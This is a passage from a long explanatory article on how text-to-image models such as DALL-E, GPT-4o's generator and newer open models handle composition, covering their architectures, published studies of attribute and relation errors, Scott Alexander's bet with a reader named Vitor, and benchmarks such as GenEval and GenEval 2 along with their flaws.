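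The most direct descendants of DALL-E represent everything as tokens. Chameleon and Emu3, both from 2024, predict text and image tokens with a single Transformer. LongCat-Next (2026) does the same on a larger scale and adds audio. Its tokeniser describes each 28×28 square of pixels with eight tokens, each refining the ones before. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 16,384 and so carries 14 bits, which gives $8 \times 14 = 112$ bits per square, or 0.14 bits per pixel. DALL-E used more, at 0.20 bits per pixel, but LongCat-Next's tokeniser is much better trained.

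Interpreting images and generating them require different representations. A network recognises a cat more easily if it ignores the cat's exact position and the texture of its fur, but it needs both details to draw the cat. Janus-Pro (2025) therefore uses one encoder for the images it interprets and separate tokens for the images it generates, and processes both with a shared Transformer.

Many unified models leave the final drawing to diffusion. Wu and colleagues write the general form as

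$$p(x \mid c) = \int p(z \mid c)\; p(x \mid z, c)\, dz,$$

where an autoregressive model produces a plan $z$ from the caption or conversation $c$, and a diffusion model renders the image $x$ from the plan. DALL-E 2 had the same two-part structure, with a single CLIP vector as its plan. The plan in a newer model can be a long sequence of tokens or the language model's internal vectors, which leaves far more room to record which object is red. BLIP3o-NEXT (2025) works this way, and so does JoyAI-Image (2026), in which a language model of 8 billion parameters guides a diffusion model of 16 billion.

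Other designs combine next-token prediction and diffusion in one network. Transfusion (2024) predicts text one token at a time but removes noise from all the patches of an image together, and it is trained with a next-token prediction loss added to a diffusion loss. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 uses the same approach with 80 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at any one time. People often call such a model autoregressive, even though it generates images by a form of diffusion.

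Combining understanding and generation in one network has not been proven to improve composition. Wu and colleagues point out that sharing a network does not guarantee that the two abilities improve each other, and that developers increasingly use further training to make this happen. Several of the strongest open systems, including Qwen-Image and Z-Image, still generate by diffusion alone and edit photographs by placing the encoded original beside the noisy patches. One practical argument the survey makes for token-based models is that reinforcement learning suits them, because each token is a separate choice that training can reward. Diffusion models, however, are easier to compress into a few fast steps.

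### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4o's generator

OpenAI has published no technical paper on GPT Image comparable to those on the three DALL-E models. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the first version as autoregressive and "natively embedded within ChatGPT". It lists three capabilities that set the generator apart from earlier ones: transforming images the user supplies, photorealism, and following detailed instructions, including those for text and diagrams. The launch post adds that OpenAI trained the model on the joint distribution of online images and text, so that it learned how images relate to language and to each other, and followed this with "aggressive post-training". Neither document gives the model's size, its tokeniser or how its tokens become pixels.

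The word "native" is also ambiguous. In the addendum's description of the safeguards, a chat model decides whether to start image generation and then calls the generator as a tool. This description would fit either a single network doing both jobs or two closely linked networks.

GPT Image can draw on the whole conversation and the pictures in it, whereas DALL-E 3 received only a rewritten prompt. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads a photograph of a cat, asks for a detective hat and a monocle, and then turns the result into a video game, a wider view of that game and its menu screens, with the same cat throughout. The newsletter Interconnects argues that using separate models to write the prompt and draw the image had caused errors, such as drawing elephants when the user had asked for an image without them, and that a single model is easier to steer.

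Gabriel Goh, who led OpenAI's image work and helped create DALL-E, speculated to The Verge that GPT-4o might render text and bind attributes better because it generates images from left to right and top to bottom. The order cannot be the whole explanation, because DALL-E generated its tokens in the same order and did both poorly. GPT-4o also had a far stronger language model and four more years of work on data and training.

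GPT-4o correctly drew "a horse riding an astronaut" when The Decoder tried the prompt. Earlier models typically reversed the roles, and DALL-E 3 had also failed. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the prompt had been a famous test for years and pictures of it had presumably reached the training data.

### What outsiders infer

The best-known clue to the design is one of OpenAI's sample pictures, which shows a woman writing on a whiteboard. The prompt, printed in the launch post, specifies what she writes. Her text covers the pros and cons of modelling text, pixels and sound with one large autoregressive Transformer, and includes a proposal to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder". A small diagram shows tokens passing through a transformer and then a diffusion stage to produce pixels. OpenAI never presented this as a description of the product, so it is at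 most a hint.

Outsiders have mostly also concluded that GPT-4o combines autoregression with diffusion. The best guess reported by Interconnects is that an autoregressive pass lays out the image patch by patch, and a diffusion model then refines that draft instead of starting from random noise. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a study of GPT-4o's pictures, also inferred a diffusion stage at the end. heise online stressed that its own analysis rested on assumptions and observations. A hybrid is the most plausible reading because open models with published designs work this way, but finished pictures are a poor guide to how a network made them, since quite different designs can leave similar traces.

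Less is known about later versions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that when Images 2.0 came out, OpenAI described it as a "generalist model" and "GPT for images", but declined to say whether it was autoregressive, diffusion-based or a hybrid. The addendum's description therefore applies with certainty only to the March 2025 model.

### Thinking before drawing: Images 2.0

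Images 2.0 has an instant mode, open to all ChatGPT users, and a thinking mode, which requires a paid subscription. Thinking mode adds the reasoning and web search that OpenAI's system card describes. The Next Web reports that the model also plans the composition, works out the spatial relations between its elements and checks its output. A single request can produce up to eight images that keep the same characters and objects. OpenAI says these additions are meant for the most complex tasks, as quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026).

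Parts of thinking mode have precedents in the DALL-E models. Planning a scene in words before drawing it extends DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting. Checking the output serves the same purpose as reranking with CLIP, except that a reasoning model can look for a specific fault, such as a missing cube. A correct picture from thinking mode therefore doesn't show that the image model would have got the caption right unaided. OpenAI has published no figures that separate the contributions of planning, search and checking.

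Wu and colleagues conjecture that GPT Image 2 runs a hidden loop in which a language model would plan the picture, a renderer would draw it, a verifier would check it against the plan, and a refiner would redo whatever failed. They base this on behaviour such as silently repairing broken images and redrawing a single region. The official description of thinking mode confirms part of this, but the loop remains a guess for instant mode. They also suspect that the system encodes an uploaded picture twice, once for fine detail and once for meaning, because small textures survive many rounds of editing. The guess is reasonable because Qwen-Image does this, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

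### Versions 2.5 and 2.6

Updates since then have focused on editing and speed. Images 2.5, released in September 2026, cut waiting times by up to half compared with 2.0. OpenAI says it is better at changing only what the user asks for, and that earlier changes are more likely to remain after later ones. Image models had generally handled repeated edits poorly, because small unwanted alterations accumulate with each round.

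It also gave users ways to avoid describing a layout in words. With a feature called Sketch, they can draw a rough arrangement for the model to follow, and they can attach comments to particular places in an image. Someone who wants the dog on the left can place it there without relying on spatial language, which DALL-E 3 handled unreliably. Developers got two models, Flare for most purposes and Sunburst for slower work that needs closer control.

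OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the training data only in general terms, as public web material, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. It does not mention the architecture. In one safety test, the image models had to answer questions meant for language models inside a picture, with the reasoning written out in a visible scratchpad. Such a test makes sense only if the generator might be able to work out an answer itself, rather than only draw what a finished description specifies.

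Images 2.6 followed in November. OpenAI says it generates images 50% faster, makes animated GIFs, and keeps characters and products more consistent between edits. At its lowest quality setting, Flare can generate an image in as little as six seconds, while the March 2025 generator often took up to a minute.

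## Tests of attributes and relations, from DALL-E to GPT-4o

Before outsiders could test DALL-E, OpenAI tested how well it combines things and published galleries with comments but no success rates. The best-known gallery shows armchairs in the shape of an avocado. OpenAI noted that in some of them, half an avocado seems to form the back of the chair and its stone the cushion. For "a tapir made of accordion", DALL-E drew a tapir with an accordion for a body, or an accordion with parts shaped like a trunk or legs. Ramesh and colleagues saw this as a "rudimentary ability to compose unusual concepts".

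DALL-E sometimes failed to combine the concepts in a caption. Given a caption for a snail with the qualities of a faucet, it might draw the two as separate objects, and it could make the same mistake with avocado armchairs. So even blends, which leave a model a lot of freedom, failed at some unreported rate.

DALL-E had more trouble with captions that required it to keep objects distinct. For a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, some pictures put sweaters on both animals, and others showed the hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. DALL-E also had trouble with the hedgehog in four coloured garments. It mixed up colours more as a caption named more objects, and OpenAI reported that the success rate "decreases sharply". The rate can fall this way even if matching each colour to its object gets no harder. If a model gives each garment the right colour 80% of the time, independently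 of the others, it gets all four right in $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of its pictures.

Rewording a caption could also leave DALL-E's gallery with no correct pictures. Each gallery shows only the pictures that CLIP ranked highest out of 512 attempts, so this suggests that DALL-E hardly ever produced a correct picture for that wording. This is less certain for colours, because CLIP barely detects when two objects have swapped colours and may have ranked correct pictures too low. Some colour errors were also unrelated to binding. DALL-E sometimes drew "navy" clothes in a lighter blue or almost black, and it confused olive with brown.

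### Fourteen hard captions for DALL-E 2

OpenAI never released DALL-E's Transformer, so outsiders did little testing before DALL-E 2. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, wrote fourteen captions aimed at weaknesses they suspected, and generated ten images for each. Five captions got at least one fully correct image, and none got ten. As they point out, the figure that matters depends on the use. A graphic artist can pick the best of ten images, but a safety-critical application needs a much higher standard.

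When a caption named two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always drew them all, and a requested feature generally appeared somewhere in the picture, though not always on the right object. Relations were harder for it to draw correctly. One caption described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope, the donkey with its mouth, and a cat jumping over the rope. All ten images contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none got more than one of the relations right.

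Another caption asked for an oil painting of a couple in evening wear, caught in a downpour with no umbrellas. Five of the ten paintings were correct, and the other five had umbrellas. Marcus and colleagues attributed this to a problem with negation. That may be right, but people in pictures of heavy rain often carry umbrellas, so the model could have drawn them even if the caption hadn't mentioned them.

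In *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) extended this kind of test to eight grammatical phenomena, including passives, word order, comparatives and negation. They found that DALL-E 2 did not handle these reliably.

### Seventy-five relations, judged by people

Captions chosen for their difficulty can't show how often a model fails on ordinary ones. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) used short captions built from 15 relations that psychologists and linguists regard as basic. Eight are physical, such as "in", "on", "under" and "tied to", and seven involve an agent, such as "pushing", "kicking" and "helping". For each relation, they randomly picked five pairs from a list of six objects and six agents, which gave 75 captions, including "a box on a knife". They ruled out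 some combinations; for example, only a blanket could cover something.

One test of relations used the first 18 images DALL-E 2 produced for each caption, without reranking, 1,350 in all. Each of 169 people saw the images for ten captions and selected every one that they thought matched. On average, they selected 22.2% of the images. The rate was 28.4% for relations with an agent and 16.9% for physical ones. Only "touching", "helping" and "kicking" had rates significantly above 25%, and no relation had a rate above 50%.

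Results varied widely between captions with the same relation. "Touching" had the highest average, at 42%, but the judges accepted 87% of the pictures of a child touching a bowl and 11% of those of a monkey touching an iguana. Conwell and Ullman suspect that a generated picture of a child and a bowl will usually show them touching, even if the caption doesn't ask for it, because pictures of the two in the training data show them that way.

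They make the same point with "a spoon in a cup", which DALL-E 2 drew easily, and "a cup on a spoon", which it did not. This pair is weaker evidence than it seems, because the preposition changes as well as the roles, and a cup is difficult to balance on a spoon. The higher scores for relations with an agent may also overstate the model's ability. The judges could see the caption, and someone who sees one robot touching another under the words "a robot helping a robot" may decide that this counts as helping.

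### One word, drawn twice

DALL-E 2 could also give one word two meanings in the same image. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) note that each word in a sentence normally has one role. The "bat" in "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but not both. DALL-E 2 drew both in 11 of 12 images. Across 17 captions containing words with two senses, it drew both senses in 164 of 204 images, or 80%.

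A word could also affect an object it did not belong to. The fish was golden in all 12 images for "a fish and a gold ingot" and in none of the 12 for "a fish and an ingot". Across six such pairs of captions, the shared property appeared in 97.2% of the test images and 15.2% of the controls. In ten more captions, the name of one object affected another object. For example, "a seal is opening a letter" produced sealed letters. This effect appeared in 92.5% of the test images and 6.6% of the controls.

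The controls vary in quality. Replacing "a seal" with "a large water mammal" changes only the suspect word, and the number of images with sealed letters fell from 10 in 12 to 1 in 12. The caption "a zebra and a street" produced pedestrian crossings, but its control was "a zebra and a gravel street". Gravel streets rarely have crossings, so this comparison can't show that the zebra caused the stripes. A caption about a horse and a street would have been a better check.

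One of their examples suggests that the leak doesn't depend on the word itself. A caption about a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site produced a bird and a construction crane, although it didn't contain the word "crane". Apparently the description called up the concept of a crane, which then led the model to draw both kinds.

Rassin and colleagues designed their captions to provoke the fault, so the 80% rate doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. More specific wording, such as "fruit bat", usually prevented it. In brief trials, the much smaller model DALL-E mini drew only the most common sense of each word. Stable Diffusion also showed the fault less often, partly because it often failed to follow the caption at all, and a model must follow a caption fairly well before it can use one word twice.

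### DALL-E 3 and the rabbit chasing the tiger

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, tested DALL-E 3 on Conwell and Ullman's 75 captions. They had to reword 25 of them, mostly because OpenAI's filters rejected words such as "kicking" and "hitting". They also sent each caption to the model without GPT-4's usual rewriting. The results therefore describe the image model alone, and a ChatGPT user might have gotten better images.

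People again selected the matching images, this time from ten per caption. DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 on every relation tested. Agreement for "on", "near" and "in" was above 0.8, compared with below 0.4 for DALL-E 2. Most of the 2022 failures on the simplest relational captions had therefore disappeared by the next model generation.

Fu and colleagues also took 30 captions and swapped the roles in each, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". This is a much cleaner test than the spoon and the cup. Agreement dropped significantly, even though the team had chosen the image style that worked best for the reversed captions. The largest losses were for "on", "in" and especially "chasing".

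"Near" and "touching" hardly changed. Both are symmetric, so swapping the objects doesn't change the meaning, and these captions serve as a built-in control. "Helping" was also stable, though it isn't symmetric. This may be because a picture of two figures standing close together can pass for either one helping the other, which would fit Conwell and Ullman's worry about charitable judges.

Fu and colleagues then combined two relations in one caption, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". They wrote 60 of these captions and generated ten images for each. Agreement was low for most combinations, though a few did fairly well, including "in" with "in" and "helping" with "near". Part of the decline follows from multiplying probabilities. If a model draws each of two relations correctly 80% of the time, independently, it should draw both correctly in 64% of images, and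 relations that score poorly alone will score much worse in pairs.

They attribute the drop on reversed captions to the rarity of unlikely scenes in DALL-E 3's training data. To test this, they compared the probability GPT-3 assigned to each caption with agreement. The correlation was 0.09 (p = 0.027), so likelihood accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The p-value also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since it treats 600 images as independent when groups of ten share a caption. And a text model's probability is a crude measure of how often a scene occurs in photographs, because it also depends on the caption's length and phrasing. The reversed captions show clearly that roles still caused trouble, but the evidence that rarity is the reason is much weaker.

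### Would bigger models fix it?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the fourteen-caption test, argued that these failures were fundamental. The main example in his May 2022 essay *Horse rides astronaut* was Google's Imagen, which drew an astronaut riding a horse very well but failed in all four published attempts at a horse riding an astronaut. Defenders of the model suggested that the training data lacked such pictures, or that the model had sensibly learned that horses don't ride. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, got the picture by wording the request differently.

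Marcus concluded that, since Imagen could draw the scene, the fault had to lie in the connection between language and images. He pointed out that these models take in a caption as a string of words without working out its grammatical structure. He therefore saw no reason to expect them to become fully sensitive to that structure.

Neyshabur's success shows that the model could draw the scene, but not that it had no information about roles. The word "riding" may have provided a weak signal about who was on top, which was outweighed by the far more common arrangement. More explicit wording may have strengthened that signal. If so, better text encoders and better data could fix the problem without any special mechanism for grammar.

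The blogger Scott Alexander expected roughly that. In *My Bet*, a post from June 2022, he went back to nine prompts from an earlier essay by Marcus, all of which the language model GPT-2 had failed. A newer version of GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. Alexander predicted that a DALL-E 3 would be "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and would fix DALL-E 2's faults in the same way.

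In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that the specific prompts didn't matter, only whether the general weakness persisted. His co-author Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had retried only the prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed if the new one had become worse at something else. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Marcus and Alexander agreed that new models would still have faults, but disagreed about what it would mean if the old faults kept disappearing.

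### The bet on five captions

Alexander made a $100 bet with a reader called Vitor, who thought that solving composition might require human-level AI. On June 1, 2025, they would give five captions to the best image model available and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three captions had at least one image that was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

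The captions are harder than Conwell and Ullman's, and several put something in an unexpected place. The cat wears the top hat, not the man, and the bell hangs from the llama's tail. DALL-E 2 failed all five. Given the fox caption, for example, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Imagen had passed on three captions. He had replaced the people in the captions with robots because Imagen would not draw people. The data-labelling company Surge AI then asked ten of its raters to judge the images. They clearly approved only the cat, split evenly on the llama and rejected the rest.

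Surge AI also had people describe the pictures without seeing the captions. Nobody said the bell was on the llama's tail or that the robot was a farmer. This is a stricter test than asking whether a picture matches its caption, because a judge who has read the caption knows what to look for. Alexander withdrew his claim.

The company's head, Edwin Chen, repeated the test with newer models and reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024) that DALL-E 3 passed two captions and Midjourney none. Prediction-market users had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning by then. In late 2024, the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reported that Google's Imagen 3 passed four captions, though Alexander counted three.

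Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o passed all five on the agreed date, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that he had won. For DALL-E 3, the table shows how many of ten images Chen's raters accepted.

| Caption, shortened | Imagen, 2022, according to Alexander | Imagen, 2022, according to Surge AI | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 | Pass |
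| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Pass | Pass | 9 of 10 | Pass |
| Digital art: child in a desert, riding a llama with a bell on its tail | Pass | Split | 0 of 10 | Pass |
| 3D render: astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 | Pass |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball | Pass | Fail | 2 of 10 | Pass |

The outcome supports Alexander's general expectation better than his specific one. He had predicted that DALL-E 3 would solve the problem, but it passed only two captions, even with a better text encoder and better training captions. GPT-4o had a different kind of generator and a far stronger language model, so size alone doesn't explain its success. Still, ordinary progress was enough to solve the problem within three years. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that GPT-4o converts captions into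 grammatical trees, although the company has disclosed very little.

### How much five passed captions prove

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, attacked the design of the bet when Alexander first claimed victory. Five captions are a tiny sample, ten tries at each are generous, and Alexander had tested several models and reported on the best. The effect of the ten tries is easy to work out. Suppose a model draws each of these captions correctly in only 10% of its images. The chance that at least one image in ten is correct is

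$$q = 1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65,$$

and the chance of passing at least three captions out of five is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k} \approx 0.77.$$

A model that got nine images out of ten wrong would therefore win the bet about three times in four, so winning is weak evidence of reliability. DALL-E 3, for example, passed on the farmer caption with only two correct images out of ten.

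GPT-4o did much better than the bet required, getting all five captions right on the first try. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each caption does this with probability $p^5$, which is about 3% for $p = 0.5$ and reaches 5% only at $p \approx 0.55$. The result would therefore be unlikely for a model that gets captions like these right less than half the time, but a model that fails on a quarter of them would still get all five right about 24% of the time ($0.75^5$).

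That calculation assumes that GPT-4o had no special advantage on these five captions, which had been public for three years by 2025. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but argued that a company could have trained on the captions, or on data made to resemble them. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. In one of Marcus's own trials, GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee, a scene similar in style to those in the bet but arranged differently.

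GPT-4o still failed on more complicated captions. Marcus asked for a stage with five characters in a fixed order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In one picture the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Alexander found that it also couldn't quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared the model to a person who hears a long request once and has to keep it all in mind.

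Google's models had not caught up with GPT-4o on reversed roles. In *Image generation*, Marcus tried "a horse riding an astronaut" in June 2025 on Imagen 4, three generations after the original Imagen, and the model failed all four times.

### Does failing sometimes mean failing to compose?

Conwell and Ullman argue that composition needs rules that work for any objects. Someone who understands "on", for example, can apply it to any two things. DALL-E 2's results were mixed, and they write that to the extent that the model draws a relation only some of the time, it is "actively *not* compositional". They think even its successes probably come from familiar scenes.

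A low success rate alone doesn't show that a model depends on familiar pairs of objects. Image models sample at random, and a model could apply a rule for "on" but still leave out an object or render it so badly that judges reject the picture. People who know grammar also misread sentences. If DALL-E 2 had succeeded 22% of the time with every pair of objects, its errors would not have suggested that it depended on familiar pairs.

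The variation in success rate between objects does support Conwell and Ullman. The rate was 87% for the child and the bowl but 11% for the monkey and the iguana, a far larger gap than chance would produce with 18 pictures each. Some of the gap could come from difficulty in drawing iguanas, which Conwell and Ullman did not test separately. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing their captions, so that the tiger and the rabbit appear in both versions, and DALL-E 3 still did worse when the rabbit was chasing the tiger. Both models depended on familiar scenes. But DALL-E 3 also drew several relations correctly in most pictures, so it makes more sense to ask how far its compositional ability extends than whether it has any.

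GPT-4o's failures need the same care. Marcus's stage caption includes five unusual characters. A model that drew each correctly 80% of the time would get all five right in about a third of its pictures, and would fail four times in a row about 20% of the time. Four failures therefore don't show that GPT-4o couldn't combine the parts. But Marcus reports similar errors in all four pictures, which suggests a specific weakness with abnormal numbers of limbs, heads and wheels.

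Such parts had also been hard for earlier models. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) compares ChatGPT's results on the same set of requests in November 2024 and July 2025. ChatGPT had up to three attempts at each request, and the experimenter described the mistakes after every wrong picture. Between the two rounds, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 with GPT-4o's own image generator. In the first round, 11 requests still failed after three attempts. The second round was much better, though not perfect. This comparison is more useful than a single success or failure because the experimenter repeated the whole set of requests, not only those that had failed before.

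## Benchmarks of composition and where current models stand

Conwell and Ullman needed 169 people to test a single model. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) notes that by 2023 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 4,000 text-to-image models and related projects, too many to test that way. Developers mostly rely instead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of captions with an automatic judge. The judge is usually another neural network that makes its own mistakes, so a benchmark score depends on the judge as well as on the image model.

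### GenEval: finding the objects

GenEval has 553 captions, all made from templates. They cover six tasks: one object, two objects, two to four of the same object, one object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects in different colours. The objects come from the 80 everyday categories of MS-COCO, because the best object detectors were trained on those.

One of the captions is "a photo of a green tennis racket and a black dog". GenEval checks a picture for it as follows:

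1. An object detector called Mask2Former outlines the objects it finds and gives each a confidence score. The program keeps those above 0.3.
2. If there is no racket or no dog among them, the picture fails.
3. The program crops the picture to the racket and replaces everything outside its outline with grey.
4. CLIP compares the crop with "a photo of a green tennis racket", "a photo of a brown tennis racket" and so on, and the closest match counts as the racket's colour. The program does the same for the dog.
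5. The picture passes only if both colours are right.

For captions with a number, the program counts the detected objects, using a stricter threshold of 0.9 because the detector otherwise finds too many. For captions with a position, it compares the centres of the two objects' boxes. A model's score is the average of its success rates on the six tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues had people check 1,200 images. GenEval's results matched the human judgments 83% of the time, not far below the 88% agreement between two people. The best model they tested, the largest version of DeepFloyd IF, scored 0.61 overall. No model scored above 15% on position or 35% on two coloured objects. Recent models score about 0.90, according to Hu, Bell and Zheng in *GenOlympiad* (2026).

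### A judge that fell behind

That rise is real, but GenEval has measured it badly. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures that eight models had made for GenEval's captions. Three people judged each picture, and the majority decided. Seven of the models are shown here, without prompt rewriting:

| Model | GenEval's score | Correct according to people |
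|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

Compared with human judgment, GenEval scores the oldest model slightly too high and the newest ones much too low. The gap reaches 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Google model better known as Nano Banana. Papers on new models often claim gains of 2 or 3 points over the previous best, so an error of this size can easily reverse a ranking. Bagel, for instance, scores higher than Nano Banana on GenEval but more than 5 points lower when people judge the images.

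Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector was trained on MS-COCO photographs, where dining tables are usually seen from above with chairs or people around them. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew tables like that. Bagel drew a dining table that the detector labeled a bench, so the picture failed. *Echo-4o* (2025) gives the example of a green hotdog. The judge often rejects correct pictures of one because hotdogs are rarely green. This bias is a particular problem in a test of composition, which is meant to cover unusual combinations.

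A later audit also suggests that GenEval rejects correct pictures. *EPIC* describes a system that checks and corrects its own pictures, 227 of which GenEval marked as failures. The language model GPT-5.5 re-examined these and judged 190 of them, or 84%, to be correct, including 75 of the 90 failures with two coloured objects and 35 of the 41 in counting. One was a picture for the racket caption, which GenEval had rejected because it classified the racket as brown. Ghosh and colleagues had warned that the detector's outline can include the holes in an object, so CLIP may have classified the colour of the background visible between the racket's strings.

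If the audit is right, the system's failure rate on GenEval was under 2% rather than the reported 10%. But a model did the audit and checked only the failures, so it could not find pictures that GenEval had wrongly passed.

With rewritten prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Nano Banana's pictures, so GenEval can no longer do much to distinguish between good models. Some developers have stopped relying on it. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports a GenEval score of 0.85 for its base model but warns that the benchmark differs substantially from human preference, and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) no longer treats it as primary evidence.

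### Asking questions about the picture

TIFA, also from 2023, replaces the detector with questions. A language model breaks the caption into questions with expected answers, and a second model, which can look at pictures, answers them. For the racket caption, the questions might be whether there is a tennis racket, what colour it is, whether there is a dog, and what colour the dog is. If $a_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ is the model's answer, the score for a picture is

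$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. A picture with a brown racket and a black dog gets three of four answers right and scores 0.75.

Questions can cover materials, actions and anything else that fits in a sentence, while GenEval's detector recognizes only 80 kinds of object. But the language model may not generate questions about every part of a long caption, and the model that answers them may get them wrong. A simpler method, VQAScore, uses a single question, whether the image shows the whole caption, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score.

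These judges also become less reliable as new image models appear. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three generations of the same question-answering model, from August 2024 to September 2025. Each generation's scores matched human judgments well for image models older than itself and less well for newer ones. Replacing the detector with a vision-language model therefore delays the drift but does not end it.

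T2I-CompBench++, the benchmark on which Infinity-8B did well, uses both methods. It checks attributes with questions, and positions and counts with a detector. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) lists eight categories in its validation set of 2,394 captions: colour, shape, texture, positions in two dimensions, positions in depth, number, other relations such as actions, and complex combinations. *EvoGen-Harness* (2026) reports an average score of 0.609 for Nano Banana and 0.353 for the open model Janus-Pro. In one category the two are nearly level, at 0.325 and 0.314, and six other models also scored close together for actions. A language model wrote some of the captions, and not all of them describe something a picture can show. Kamath and colleagues cite one that begins "The rich, complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate".

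In *SANEval*, Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores track human opinion. Four people rated 500 pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers correlated their ratings with scores from three automatic judges. The correlation was −0.03 for GenEval's judge and −0.02 for T2I-CompBench++'s. SANEval's own judge reached 0.22, but this fell to 0.10 when the researchers stopped rounding the average human rating. The test was hard on GenEval, which was designed to pass or fail its own simple captions rather than to grade others. Still, none of the three is a good guide to whether a single picture is right. Averages over many captions are more dependable, provided that the judge's errors don't favour one model.

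### Correct parts and correct pictures

GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' replacement for GenEval, has 800 captions built from 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and the numbers two to seven. Each object, attribute, relation or number in a caption counts as one part, and the benchmark has 100 captions for each length from three to ten parts. "Three pink pigs" has three parts, and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten.

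For half of the benchmark, people marked every part of each picture as right or wrong. This gives each model two scores: the share of correct parts and the share of pictures with every part correct. All the models below except SDXL received rewritten prompts.

| Model | Parts correct | Pictures fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| Bagel | 76.8% | 22.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 80.4% | 29.5% |
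| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 85.3% | 35.8% |

So the best model got about six parts in seven right but only about one picture in three. As with the hedgehog's four garments, most of that gap follows from multiplication: if errors are independent, $n$ parts with a success rate of $p$ are all right with probability $p^n$. Ten parts at 95% each give

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

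so 40% of the pictures contain at least one mistake. To get 95% of ten-part pictures fully right, a model would need about 99.5% on each part.

The same rule comes close to Qwen-Image's result. With $p = 0.853$, averaging $p^n$ over captions of three to ten parts gives 38%, against the 35.8% that people found. This doesn't prove that the errors are independent, because two opposite effects may cancel. Some parts are much harder than others, which makes fully correct pictures rarer than the rule predicts, while mistakes that cluster in the same pictures make them more common. But errors on individual parts can explain why a model that gets 85% of parts right fails most captions, without assuming a separate inability to combine things.

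Some evidence suggests that each part also becomes harder to draw correctly when a caption has more parts. In *EPIC*'s tests, FLUX.2-dev, an open model from late 2025, scored 73% on captions with three parts and 18% on captions with ten. If the parts succeed or fail independently, those scores imply about 90% accuracy per part on the short captions and 84% on the long ones. The longer captions also contain more numbers and relations, so the drop may come from the kinds of parts rather than how many there are. *Imag-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of 1,140 captions that varies the number of objects and the number of rules separately, found that difficulty depends mainly on how many rules a picture must satisfy and how they attach to particular objects, and less on the caption's length.

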